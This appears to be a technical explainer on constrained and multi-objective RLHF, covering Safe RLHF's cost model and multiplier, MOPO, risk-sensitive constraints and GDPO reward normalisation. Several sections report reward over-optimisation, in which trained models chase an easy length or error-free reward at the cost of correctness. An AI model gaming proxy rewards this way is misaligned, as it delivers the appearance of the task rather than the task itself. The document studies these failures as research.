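Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime. The annotators then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a well-organised answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

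Annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time, respectively) than when they gave one overall preference (62%). Training on the overall preferences improved helpfulness, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, $R$. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train a *cost model*, $C$, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. For a pair in which $y_a$ is more harmful than $y_b$, its loss is

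$$-\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_a) - C(x,y_b)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(s_a\, C(x,y_a)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(s_b\, C(x,y_b)\big)$$

where $s$ is +1 for a response that annotators marked as unsafe and −1 for a safe one. The first term fits the ranking. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

Like the extra term in Llama 2's safety loss, these labels remove the arbitrary offset in preference scores. If two unsafe responses have costs of 3 and 1, the two label terms add about 0.4 to the loss. Subtracting 4 from both costs leaves the ranking term unchanged but raises the label terms to about 4.4, because the costs are now negative and wrongly classify both responses as safe.

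On test data, the first cost model put 96% of responses on the correct side of zero, and the models from the two later rounds did so for about 85%. Dai and colleagues also tried using a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, without the rankings, but this improved harmlessness far less.

### How the multiplier moves

Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

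$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and $-d$ is the highest average cost allowed. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this into a problem without a constraint:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d\big)\Big]$$

For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the policy trains on the combined reward $R - \lambda C$. The multiplier is adjusted in the opposite direction, so that breaking the limit becomes more expensive for as long as it continues. Training alternates between the two, updating the multiplier by

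$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\, \lambda\, \big(\bar C + d\big)$$

where $\bar C$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is a step size. The table shows three updates with the settings from the third round of training: a limit of −3, a step size of 0.04 and a starting multiplier of 1. The average costs are invented.

| Update | Average cost | Excess over the limit | λ before | λ after |
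|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| 3 | −6 | −3 | 1.35 | 1.15 |

At the second update, the average cost is already below zero, which counts as safe, but the multiplier keeps rising because the limit is −3. It falls only once the average cost drops below −3.

These changes affect which responses training favours. Suppose a full but harmful answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 2, and a safe but partial answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. At $\lambda = 1$, both have a combined reward of 2. After the first, second and third updates, the safe answer's combined reward is higher by 0.66, 1.04 and 0.44 respectively.

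Because $\lambda$ also appears on the right-hand side of the update, a small multiplier changes slowly. An excess of 5 raises a multiplier of 1 by 22% but a multiplier of 0.1 by only 2%. If a policy has been well within the limit for a long time and then becomes harmful, the penalty will take a while to grow back.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies Safe RLHF's update to models that handle images as well as text, and *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives a version that works with GRPO.

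### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from their reproduction of Alpaca-7B and trained three models in turn, Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round they sampled three to six responses per prompt, collected new labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran reinforcement learning. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses to the prompt set.

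Annotators judged 53% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.5% of Beaver-v3's. Human and GPT-4 judges also compared the models in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the results to Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. According to the human judges, Beaver-v3 gained 364 points in helpfulness and 238 in harmlessness over Alpaca-7B, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. According to GPT-4, the gains were 245 and 268 points. In the third round, when the model was already fairly safe, training mostly maintained harmlessness and improved helpfulness.

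The gains come from the whole procedure, including fresh data and attacks in later rounds, so they don't show how much the constraint contributed. To test this separately, Dai and colleagues trained models on $R - \nu C$ with the weight $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and had GPT-4 compare each with Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than Safe RLHF.

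This result is a little surprising, since some fixed weight should in theory match the constrained policy. The best weight may have been between two of those tested, or changing the weight during training may lead to a better policy than keeping it at its final value throughout. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, the constrained method avoided a search over weights spanning four orders of magnitude.

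### Rewards that stop tracking quality

Safe RLHF limits harm but sets no upper limit on the helpfulness reward, which is risky if the helpfulness reward model is inaccurate at high scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and training a second to imitate it. Optimising a policy too far against the second model can lower its score from the first.

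Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied what happens when several rewards are combined. They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. METEOR measures how closely the words match those of the real next line. The intent score measures whether the line has the same purpose as the real one, such as asking a question or giving information.

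As a proxy for real quality, they averaged six other automatic measures, three for overlap with the real line and three for variety. They chose this average because it would eventually fall as either reward rose, not to model human preferences. The experiment therefore tests a remedy for over-optimisation in a setting designed to produce it.

They located the turning points, which they call *proxy points*, in two steps:

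1. They trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and recorded the quality score along the way. In both cases, quality rose and then fell.
2. They fitted a curved surface to the data from all these runs, predicting quality from the two rewards together, and took its highest point. They ignored regions with little data.

The highest point on the surface differed from the two separate turning points because the rewards are correlated. The safe limit for one reward therefore depends on the level of the other. The main experiments used targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

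Moskovitz and colleagues then tried several ways of using these values as constraints. The most successful one minimises the policy's KL divergence from the original model while requiring each reward to equal its target. An equality constraint can have a negative multiplier, so a reward that overshoots its target becomes a penalty. A version that required each reward to reach *at least* its target did nearly as well, although its intent score drifted past the target. Both beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights. The researchers had used ten trial runs for PPO, the same number they used to find the proxy points. A third version, which maximised the weighted sum while capping each reward, did worse, apparently because its training was unstable.

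Setting the targets 10% lower made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner, and setting them 10% higher led to over-optimisation. Targets from the joint surface worked better than those found for each reward separately. When training ran three times as long, quality held up better with the constraints than with fixed weights.

Finding the targets this way takes many runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for them during a single run of twice the normal length. The algorithm proposes a pair of targets, trains until the policy reaches them or runs out of time, measures quality and proposes another pair. This gave good results with much less computation. They caution that few pairs were achievable in this task, so the search may have started close to a good pair.

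Every version of the method needs some access to the true measure of quality, which in practice means people or a trusted judge. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the method as a baseline and replaces the simple text measures with a learned reward model. This version still needs a second, "gold" model to locate the proxy point, and it takes the most conservative estimate from several runs.

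### Lower bounds on preferences in MOPO

Safe RLHF and Moskovitz and colleagues both put limits on scores. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* introduces a method, MOPO, that puts them on preference probabilities and needs no reward model. Let $P_k(\pi \succ \mu)$ be the probability that labellers prefer the policy's response to one from a comparison policy $\mu$ on objective $k$. With objective 1 as the primary objective, the problem is

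$$\max_\pi\; P_1(\pi \succ \mu) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_k(\pi \succ \mu) \ge b_k \;\text{ for each secondary objective } k$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. These bounds are easier to interpret than a limit on a cost score. A bound of 0.6 on harmlessness means that labellers should find the policy's response less harmful than the comparison at least 60% of the time.

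For given multipliers, the best policy has the familiar exponential form, with probabilities in place of rewards:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{p_1(y) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, p_k(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $p_k(y)$ is the chance that response $y$ beats a response from $\mu$ on objective $k$. Suppose response A has a 70% chance on the primary objective and 30% on harmlessness, while B has 50% and 70%. Training favours A when the multiplier is zero and B when it is above 0.5.

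At each training step, the algorithm first estimates how well the policy does on each secondary objective. It then raises the multiplier of any objective below its bound and lowers the other multipliers, though never below zero. Finally, it trains the policy to imitate responses already in the dataset, weighted by the formula, so the policy doesn't have to generate new ones.

An estimate from limited data can make a policy appear to meet a bound when it doesn't. MOPO therefore reweights the data, within a set KL distance, to make the policy look worse, which gives a pessimistic estimate. The published formula appears to lack a minus sign, because as printed it gives more weight to the cases in which the policy does well.

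In practice, the algorithm sets the bounds by resetting each one at regular intervals to a fraction of the score that an earlier version of the policy achieved. The developer doesn't have to search for good values, but the guarantee is weaker. With a fraction of 0.9, a policy whose score falls to the bound before every reset could lose 27% of its original score after three resets without violating a bound. The reference model also changes, so the KL penalty doesn't keep the policy close to where it started.

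The experiments used phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives normalised rewards for training on three objectives at once and for reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone.

| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
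| DPO on pairs where the objectives agree | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

MOPO beat MODPO on all three objectives. It also beat Rewards-in-Context, which puts the desired rewards in the prompt, on helpfulness and humour, but not on harmlessness. MOPO's score on helpfulness, the primary objective, is about half that of the model trained for helpfulness alone. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), a dissertation by the method's lead developer, describes MOPO as scaling to models with several billion parameters.

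### Rare but severe failures

A limit on average cost lets very safe responses offset very harmful ones. If 95 responses have a cost of −1 and five have a cost of 15, the average is −0.2. The policy meets a limit of zero, although one response in twenty is seriously harmful.

One alternative is to look only at the worst cases. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that replaced the average reward with *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst responses, which make up a chosen fraction of the total. In the example, the CVaR of the cost for the worst 5% of responses is 15, far above the limit.

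Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the policy's whole range of costs with the reference model's. Their method, RAD, lines up both sets of costs from lowest to highest and measures how much cheaper the policy is at each position:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\, \max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost that a fraction $q$ of responses do not exceed, $w(q)$ is the weight on that quantile, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. Putting all the weight on the highest costs targets the CVaR. As in Safe RLHF, a multiplier enforces the constraint.

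With equal weights, this constraint counts the positions where the policy's cost is lower than the reference model's but ignores those where it is higher. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, while the policy's responses have a cost of −11 in 95% of cases and 50 in the rest. The improvement is 10.45, which meets the requirement of 10 used in the experiments. The policy would fail Safe RLHF's limit, which Chittepu and colleagues set at −10 for comparison, because its average cost is about −8. They acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the policy's cost is not higher than the reference model's at any position, and say that training usually brings the policy close to this. If only the worst 5% were weighted, the policy in this example would fail their constraint too.

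They trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails with seven choices of weights, four of which are shown in the table. The cost model classified responses as safe or unsafe, and GPT-4o-mini compared responses to adversarial prompts from HarmBench, which was not used in training.

| Method | Safe responses, BeaverTails | Less harmful than Safe RLHF, HarmBench | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
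| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, worst cases only (CVaR) | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30% | 21% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% | 20% |

Power and exponential weights increase gradually with a response's cost. Both made the model safer than Safe RLHF did, and about as helpful as measured by the reward model. The CVaR version had the most safe responses but was less helpful. Its worst responses had lower costs than Safe RLHF's, but its average cost was higher, so a limit on average cost would have wrongly favoured Safe RLHF. The HarmBench differences are modest, and for CVaR they are within the variation between training runs.

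HC-RLHF (2025) requires high confidence that the policy's average harm is within the limit, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains. This protects against errors in estimating the average from a sample. But a policy with rare severe failures can still pass, because the limit applies to the average.

### Choosing the limit

The choice of limit matters as much as the choice of weight. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) tested several limits on average cost with Alpaca-7B. Looser limits made the model more helpful and less harmless, much as a lower safety weight would. The algorithm started from a policy already trained with a multiplier of 2, so trying another limit took only 20 steps and less than an hour.

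*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes LARA, a method that adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters. A developer could then change the limit without retraining, but each response would take more computation.

Moskovitz and colleagues' search and MOPO's resets set limits automatically, but neither can determine how much harm is acceptable. The search requires a quality measure that already reflects that judgement, and the resets depend on what the policy has achieved so far.

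### Multipliers that oscillate

The multiplier responds to a policy's past behaviour, so it tends to overshoot. It keeps rising until the average cost falls below the limit, and by then it may be high enough to make the policy overcautious. It then falls until the policy becomes harmful again. Agnihotri lists oscillation and weak enforcement of the limits as common problems with Lagrangian methods.

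Moskovitz and colleagues reduced swings in the multipliers by keeping them within a fixed range and making them respond faster when the policy crossed a limit. They point out that the theory guarantees a good result for the average over training, but not for the final policy. If a multiplier swings between 0.5 and 1.5 around an ideal value of 1, its average is right, but the released model comes from a single moment in training, when the multiplier may be too high or too low.

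*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) presents an algorithm that damps the swings by predicting the next gradient and using the prediction to correct each update of the policy and the multipliers. The paper proves that the final policy then converges to the best one within the limits. The basic proof assumes that the algorithm can adjust the policy's probabilities directly, but in a real language model they can be changed only through the parameters.

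*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty can't oscillate, but the developer must again choose its size before training.

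## A length reward added to a correctness reward in the GDPO experiments

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which takes time and money. Developers therefore often add a secondary reward for staying under a length limit to the primary reward for a correct answer. The length reward is much easier to obtain, because almost any model can learn to stop earlier but may be unable to solve a hard problem. As a result, training can maximise the length reward at the expense of correctness.

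Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *GDPO*, an NVIDIA paper presented at the ICML conference. They also proposed group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), which rescales each reward separately before adding them up. Most of their rewards are rule checks, such as whether the final answer matches the known one, but developers can combine learned scores in the same way. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) applies GDPO to an image generator, using one score for how closely the image follows the prompt and another, PickScore, that predicts which images people prefer. Training on both raised the first by 10.5% and the second by 3.5%, while training on either alone made the other worse.

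### How GRPO compares responses

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses and adds up the rewards of each to get a total $R_j$. It then computes an *advantage* for each response:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO uses the group's mean reward in place of PPO's value function, so it doesn't need to train one. Subtracting the mean also removes the arbitrary offset that a learned reward has for each prompt.

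Dividing by the standard deviation loses information, however. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards worth 1 point each. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71 (using the sample formula, which divides by $G-1$), so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are the same. Liu and colleagues argue that the second case should produce a stronger update, because the better response satisfies both objectives rather than one.

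One fix is to skip the division, as DeepSeek did for its V3.2 model, which makes the advantages ±0.5 in the first case and ±1 in the second. But Liu and colleagues found that in larger groups the number of distinct advantages is only slightly higher than with GRPO, and the method failed badly in one of their experiments.

### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO changes the order of operations:

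1. Within each group, subtract the mean of each reward and divide by that reward's own standard deviation.
2. Multiply each normalised reward by its weight and add up the results.
3. Normalise these sums again over the whole batch of prompts.

With $r_{k,j}$ for reward $k$ of response $j$, the first two steps are

$$A_{k,j} = \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}, \qquad A_j = \sum_k w_k\, A_{k,j}$$

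The third step stops the advantages from growing as the developer adds more rewards. Without it, some of Liu and colleagues' training runs failed to converge. The table gives the advantages for the two-response example with equal weights, before the third step.

| Rewards of the first response | Rewards of the second | Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
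| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO separates the first two cases. It can also separate responses within a group that have the same total, and *BalCapRL* (2026), which uses a variant of GDPO for image captions, proves that it generally does. It doesn't in one of Liu and colleagues' examples, where three responses each earn one point, two of them from the first reward and the third from the second. The two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel, as in the last row of the table, and the advantages are zero, not non-zero as Liu and colleagues say.

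### Tool calling

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. The correctness reward, from −3 to 3, was based on how well the tools and parameters in the model's calls matched the correct ones. The format reward was 1 if the response had the required structure and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues trained each model five times with each method and averaged the results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use.

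| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both objectives, by a few points for the smaller model and less for the larger one. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so correctness probably dominated the total reward in GRPO. Some of GDPO's gain may come from giving format more influence. A larger format weight in GRPO might have had the same effect, but Liu and colleagues did not try one.

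### Shorter answers to mathematical problems

The second experiment used two DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained on about 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 responses per problem. Each response received one reward for a correct final answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Both rewards were 0 or 1.

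With both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness reward fell. The correctness reward then recovered, more fully with GDPO. After about 400 steps, it began to fall again with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO.

All three models became less accurate on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the hardest of the five benchmarks, whether they were trained with GRPO or GDPO. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for instance, fell from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and to 56.9% with GDPO. Before training, 71% of its responses were longer than 4,000 tokens, and afterwards almost none were. On the other benchmarks, accuracy mostly held steady or rose.

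Responses to easy questions can be shortened more. Li (2026) reports that DRPO, a different method for shortening reasoning, made responses 77% shorter on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems, with a 1.1% loss in performance.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues then changed the length reward so that only correct responses could earn it:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response is within 4,000 tokens and correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

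This is a *conditioned reward*, a secondary reward that a response can earn only if its primary reward reaches a set level. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. "Over length" is the share of responses longer than 4,000 tokens.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME over length | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Average over length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
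| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |

Conditioning raised AIME accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO. It also made responses somewhat longer, especially with GRPO, where 29% of AIME responses exceeded the length limit. Only GDPO with the conditioned reward improved on the model's original AIME accuracy. Liu and colleagues didn't train a model on correctness alone, so the results don't show how much the length reward still reduced accuracy. AIME also has only 30 problems a year, and they report repeated runs only for tool calling, so differences of a few points could be partly chance.

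To see why conditioning helps, suppose the policy writes 16 responses to a problem. Seven are correct and short, one is correct but too long, and eight are wrong and short. With equal weights, the advantages before GDPO's final normalisation are as follows.

| Response | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 2.07 |
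| Correct, too long | −0.85 | −2.78 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Wrong, short | −0.85 | −0.72 | −0.94 | −1.82 |

With the plain reward, GRPO gives the long correct response the same advantage as the wrong ones, because each earns one point. GDPO gives it a much lower advantage. Only one response in 16 breaks the length limit, so the standard deviation of the length reward is 0.25, and dividing by it turns a small shortfall into a penalty of 3.75, which leaves this correct response with the largest advantage in the group by magnitude, and a negative one.

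With the conditioned reward, a wrong response gets no reward for being short, so a correct response always has a higher advantage than a wrong one in the same group, under either method and with any positive weights.

Conditioning makes no difference when every response in the group is correct, so a long response loses as much as it would with the plain reward. The pressure to be brief therefore stays strong on problems the model can already solve and weakens on those it usually gets wrong. This may be why only 1.4% of GDPO's responses were over length on MATH, where the model is right 94% of the time, compared with 12.3% on AIME.

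### Why a lower weight changed so little

If accuracy falls, a developer might lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this with the same 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Each cell gives AIME accuracy, then the share of responses over the length limit.

| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
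| 1.0 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

With the plain length reward, cutting its weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the over-length rate by at most 1.3 points. Even at 0.25, at least 95% of responses stayed within the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a model's tendency to maximise the easier reward whatever its weight. A weight matters only when two rewards compete. If the policy can shorten most responses without making them wrong, it gains from doing so at any positive weight.

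In GRPO, the normalisation can also cancel the length reward's weight. If all 16 responses are correct and one is too long, only the length reward differs between them. Multiplying it by 0.25 shrinks each reward's difference from the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the long response has an advantage of −3.75 whether the weight is 1 or 0.25.

GDPO applies the weight after dividing, so the division doesn't cancel it within a group. But the weight may have to be very low to offset the effect of the division. In the earlier example with eight wrong responses, halving the length weight raises the long correct response's advantage from −2.78 to −0.91, which is still slightly below a wrong response's −0.84. A weight of 0.25 raises it to 0.03. How low the weight must be depends on how many responses in the group are correct and how many are short.

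Changing the length reward's weight had more effect with the conditioned reward, because the model could no longer gain reward by shortening wrong answers. With GRPO, each cut in the weight made more responses exceed the length limit. With GDPO, nearly all of the change on AIME came from the first cut, which raised the over-length rate from 12% to 32% without improving accuracy.

These results also help separate the effect of GDPO from that of conditioning. GRPO with a conditioned reward and a length weight of 0.5 reached an average accuracy of 70.4% across the five benchmarks, the same as GDPO with a weight of 1. However, 17.1% of GRPO's responses were over the length limit, compared with 4.9% of GDPO's.

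Some length rewards can be controlled better through their weights. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that response length grew smoothly as a different length penalty was relaxed. At full strength, the penalty made responses much shorter, but the model improved little over its starting point. At about a third of that strength, the model kept most of the improvement and still wrote much shorter responses.

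### Three rewards for code

In the third experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 24,000 programming problems. The primary reward was the share of test cases that the program passed. A response could earn the length reward only if its program passed all of them. Some runs added a third reward for programs that ran without errors, even if their output was wrong. The table averages the results over four benchmarks.

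| Training | Tests passed | Over length | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, three rewards | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, GDPO's programs passed more tests than GRPO's at about the same length. With three, GDPO was better on length and errors, but its programs no longer passed more tests. Adding the third reward, for running without errors, cut GDPO's error rate by about a third but lowered the share of tests passed on all four benchmarks, by up to 3.3 points. This is a smaller version of the AIME problem, since an incorrect program can earn the full third reward.

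### When separate normalisation does harm

Magnifying rare differences in reward helps if they matter, for example if only one of 16 responses solves a hard problem, but hurts if they are trivial or wrong.

A small constant in the denominator does little to stabilise rewards that are nearly the same for every response in a group, although *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO, relies on it for this purpose. In the code on NVIDIA's *DLER GDPO* page, the constant is 0.0001. It prevents division by zero when all the rewards are identical. But when one yes-or-no reward in 16 differs, the standard deviation is 0.25, and the constant makes no practical difference. Even for a learned score with a standard deviation of 0.001, it reduces the normalised values by only 9%.

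Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, tested how noise in the length reward affects correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GDPO on correctness and length, and set the length reward to zero for an arbitrary share of responses. Final correctness fell by only 0.2 points when the share was 10%, but by 5.9 points when it was 30%. Training with clean rewards had raised correctness by about 10 to 12 points, so the 30% noise removed about half of that gain. Each result comes from a single run.

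Splitting the reward into many parts can also dilute the primary objective. With five equally weighted rewards, correctness supplies only one of the five normalised terms. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 collection of notes on reinforcement learning, records four attempts to use variants of GDPO, none of which beat the existing method. The notes attribute two of the failures to dilution of the correctness signal. The other two involved a crash or running out of memory, so the evidence is weak. The notes conclude that secondary rewards should depend on correctness instead of being added to it on an equal scale.

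### Independent tests

Three later papers each compared GDPO with GRPO on summed rewards and with a new method of its own. The table shows average accuracy on each paper's benchmarks.

| Test | Model | GRPO, summed rewards | GDPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 39.0% | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| Mathematics, Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.3% | 14.7% | 47.5% |
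| Tool calling, Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0% | 52.7% | 56.7% |
| Tool calling, Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.4% | 60.1% | 63.0% |
| Mathematics, Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 33.2% | 42.6% | 49.9% |
| Code, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Code, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

The worst results for GDPO come from *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026), which used a plain length reward with the same limit of 4,000 tokens. Models trained with GDPO almost always met the limit, but their accuracy fell far below the untrained models' 25.8% and 33.3%. On tool calling, GDPO was slightly more accurate than GRPO for both models, but the larger model followed the required format less often with GDPO (68% of the time) than with GRPO (76%).

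Jiang and colleagues also tested a version without the final normalisation over the batch. It reached 38.8% and 45.4% in mathematics, close to GRPO's results. The collapse therefore seems to come from this normalisation, which made training more stable for Liu and colleagues, or from how Jiang and colleagues implemented it.

One possible reason is that normalising over the batch magnifies whatever variation is left. If only 8 of 128 groups contain any differences in reward, it multiplies their advantages by about four. Liu and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose responses all earn the same reward, but Jiang and colleagues do not describe doing this.

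They also trained models on correctness alone, a control missing from Liu and colleagues' experiments. The larger model reached 52.6%, so adding the length reward in GRPO lowered its score by about six points. It lowered the smaller model's score by one point.

Wang and colleagues used a stricter length reward, which began to fall after 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048. GDPO shortened the average response from 2,212 tokens to 487, and accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.6%. GRPO did even worse, but its run included a format reward and a KL penalty that the other runs lacked, so the results aren't directly comparable.

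*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports coding tests with seven weighted rewards for such things as syntax, passing tests and speed. GDPO was 1.6 points ahead of GRPO for the largest of four models and level with it for the other three. Taken together, these tests show a modest but unreliable advantage for GDPO over GRPO in most settings, and they confirm that a plain length reward can do serious damage under either method.

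### Rival ways to normalise

*MO-GRPO* (2025), published four months before GDPO, had already tried to make all rewards contribute equally within GRPO by reweighting them according to their variance. It outperformed GRPO on machine translation and instruction following, where GRPO tended to optimise one objective at the expense of the others.

Two of the newer methods go back to the summed reward and change only what it is divided by. With the weights included in the rewards, their advantages are

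$$A_j^{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\sum_k \sigma_k}, \qquad A_j^{\text{CorrGRPO}} = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{kl}}}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ in the group and $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$. Jiang and colleagues present DVAO as giving more weight to rewards that vary more, but multiplying each normalised reward by its standard deviation just restores the original differences. CorrGRPO makes updates smaller when the rewards rise and fall together and larger when they conflict.

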